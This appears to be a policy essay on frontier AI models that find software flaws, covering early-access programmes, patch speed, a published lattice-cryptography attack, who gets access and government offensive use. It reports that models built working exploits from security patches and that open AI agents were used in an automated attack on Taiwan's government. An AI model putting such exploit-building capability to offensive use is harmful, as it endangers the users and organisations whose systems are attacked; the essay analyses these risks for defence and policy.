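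A lead of six or seven months is long enough for some repairs. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in the first month, the supplier takes three months to patch it, and users need another 43 days to install the patch. That takes about five and a half months, so the flaw is gone before an equally good open model arrives. If the lead is only four months, AISI's lower estimate, attackers would have a similar model at about the time the supplier released the patch.

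In June 2026, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that progress in open models had made the dispute about who should have Mythos irrelevant. That is too strong if early access has already let people fix some of the most dangerous flaws. But the argument is right about new flaws, because programmers keep writing code and each new closed model can find bugs that the last one missed. Early access would therefore have to be repeated with every generation of models.

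### Whether repair can keep up

Open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported in the project's first 45 days. At that pace, patching all 1,596 flaws reported by then would take about two years. The pace has probably risen since, because many of the reports were new in May and a patch takes time to write. But Anthropic was preparing to report another 827 serious flaws when it published those figures.

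AI also makes it easier to work back from a published patch to an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. The Windows result is more striking because the model did not have the source code.

Attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn security fixes into exploits. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. For six releases, the model produced exploits that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each. Open-source developers who work in public could reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after writing them.

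Repairs that cover a whole family of flaws would help too. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one possible attack at random in each round. If 1,000 attacks work and each repair stops only one, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair stops a family of ten, it takes about 520. The calculation assumes that later updates never undo a repair. They suggest checking this by testing every update against a growing collection of old attacks and harmless inputs.

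Faster patching has its own risks. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026). But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Hospitals and airlines can reasonably want to test an update before they install it, though one confirmed case doesn't show that hurried patching is generally worse than waiting.

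The effect on actual attacks is still uncertain. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that the world would have coped if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April. After a wave of serious flaws in late October, including ones in PHP and the software platform GitLab, Lambert largely stood by this view but was more nervous. Lambert points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

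The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous evidence. Companies disclose more flaws when defenders find and fix more of them, so a high count can mean that early access is working. The number of successful attacks would be a better measure, but companies often conceal these attacks.

### Publishing an attack on encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The encryption relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which become extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. One paper describes a faster quantum method for solving certain problems of this kind, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

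Many organisations are adopting two standards that rely on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but still advised organisations to continue replacing older encryption. On 3 December, the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

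This decision differs from reporting a flaw in Firefox because no single supplier can patch a mathematical weakness. Every organisation that uses a weak system has to replace it, which can take years, and designers need to know about the attack before they choose a replacement. Publication also let independent cryptographers check which systems were at risk. Keeping the method secret might have delayed better attacks, though probably not for long if other companies' models could find it too.

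Anthropic had little to lose by publishing the attack. It needs a powerful quantum computer and does not break the main standards, so it was of little immediate use to criminals. The company also gained recognition for an important mathematical result. An intelligence agency that made the same discovery might have kept it secret in the hope of one day reading a rival's messages. A company has less reason to do so unless it expects to sell the method to a government.

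Deciding whether to publish would be much harder for an attack on encryption that people already use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the existence of separate, unpublished discoveries of this kind. They led American officials to urge a faster move to new encryption, although the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Keeping those details private while users switch is closer to Anthropic's policy on software flaws. The lattice papers are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a discovery that could cause immediate harm.

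### Choosing who gets access

Early access can give a company an advantage over its rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, were among Glasswing's launch partners, while most of their competitors had to wait. A bank with early access could fix its own systems first, and attackers might then turn to other banks. The advantage is smaller when a partner repairs widely used software, because a safer Windows or Linux helps its rivals too.

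Z.ai argues that a few closed companies shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that small security teams and open-source developers need them too. It has promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide them with its models. The argument also serves Z.ai's commercial interests, since its open model competes with the restricted ones. But there is a real case for widening access, because large partners are the organisations most able to buy good security anyway. Vetting becomes harder, though, as the number of users grows.

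Governments can distort competition more abruptly. In June 2026 the US government decided to block foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the suspension as an opening for Chinese companies. Pedhapati and colleagues say their firm tests open-weight models because of export controls and because hidden safeguards can make a closed model worse at security work without the customer being told why.

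A restriction that drives defenders to models with fewer safeguards may therefore weaken the companies that screen their users. But a government sometimes has good reason to intervene, because it may know about threats that a developer doesn't. It could limit the damage to competition by publishing its criteria, admitting rival companies on the same terms and setting an end date for the restriction. Under OpenAI's rules, no purchase or contract guarantees access, so a rich customer can't simply buy it, but the company still has wide discretion over whom it approves.

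### Government work

Governments are the customers most likely to want a model for attack. The NSA already uses Mythos this way, and US Cyber Command has money from Congress for work on AI. No AI developer appears to have published a contract to carry out offensive operations itself, but developers still earn money by supplying models to agencies that do. A developer with a large supply contract would have a reason to improve its model's ability to write exploits, even if most of its other customers wanted repairs.

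OpenAI takes applications for Daybreak from governments, but it says the product is for authorised defensive work. It also bans tests on systems that a customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test, but doesn't specify who must give permission. A company in the August 2026 programme against foreign criminals would have written approval from American officials but not from the owner of the computer it entered. The word "defensive" suggests that OpenAI would refuse such a customer, though it could agree different terms in a private contract.
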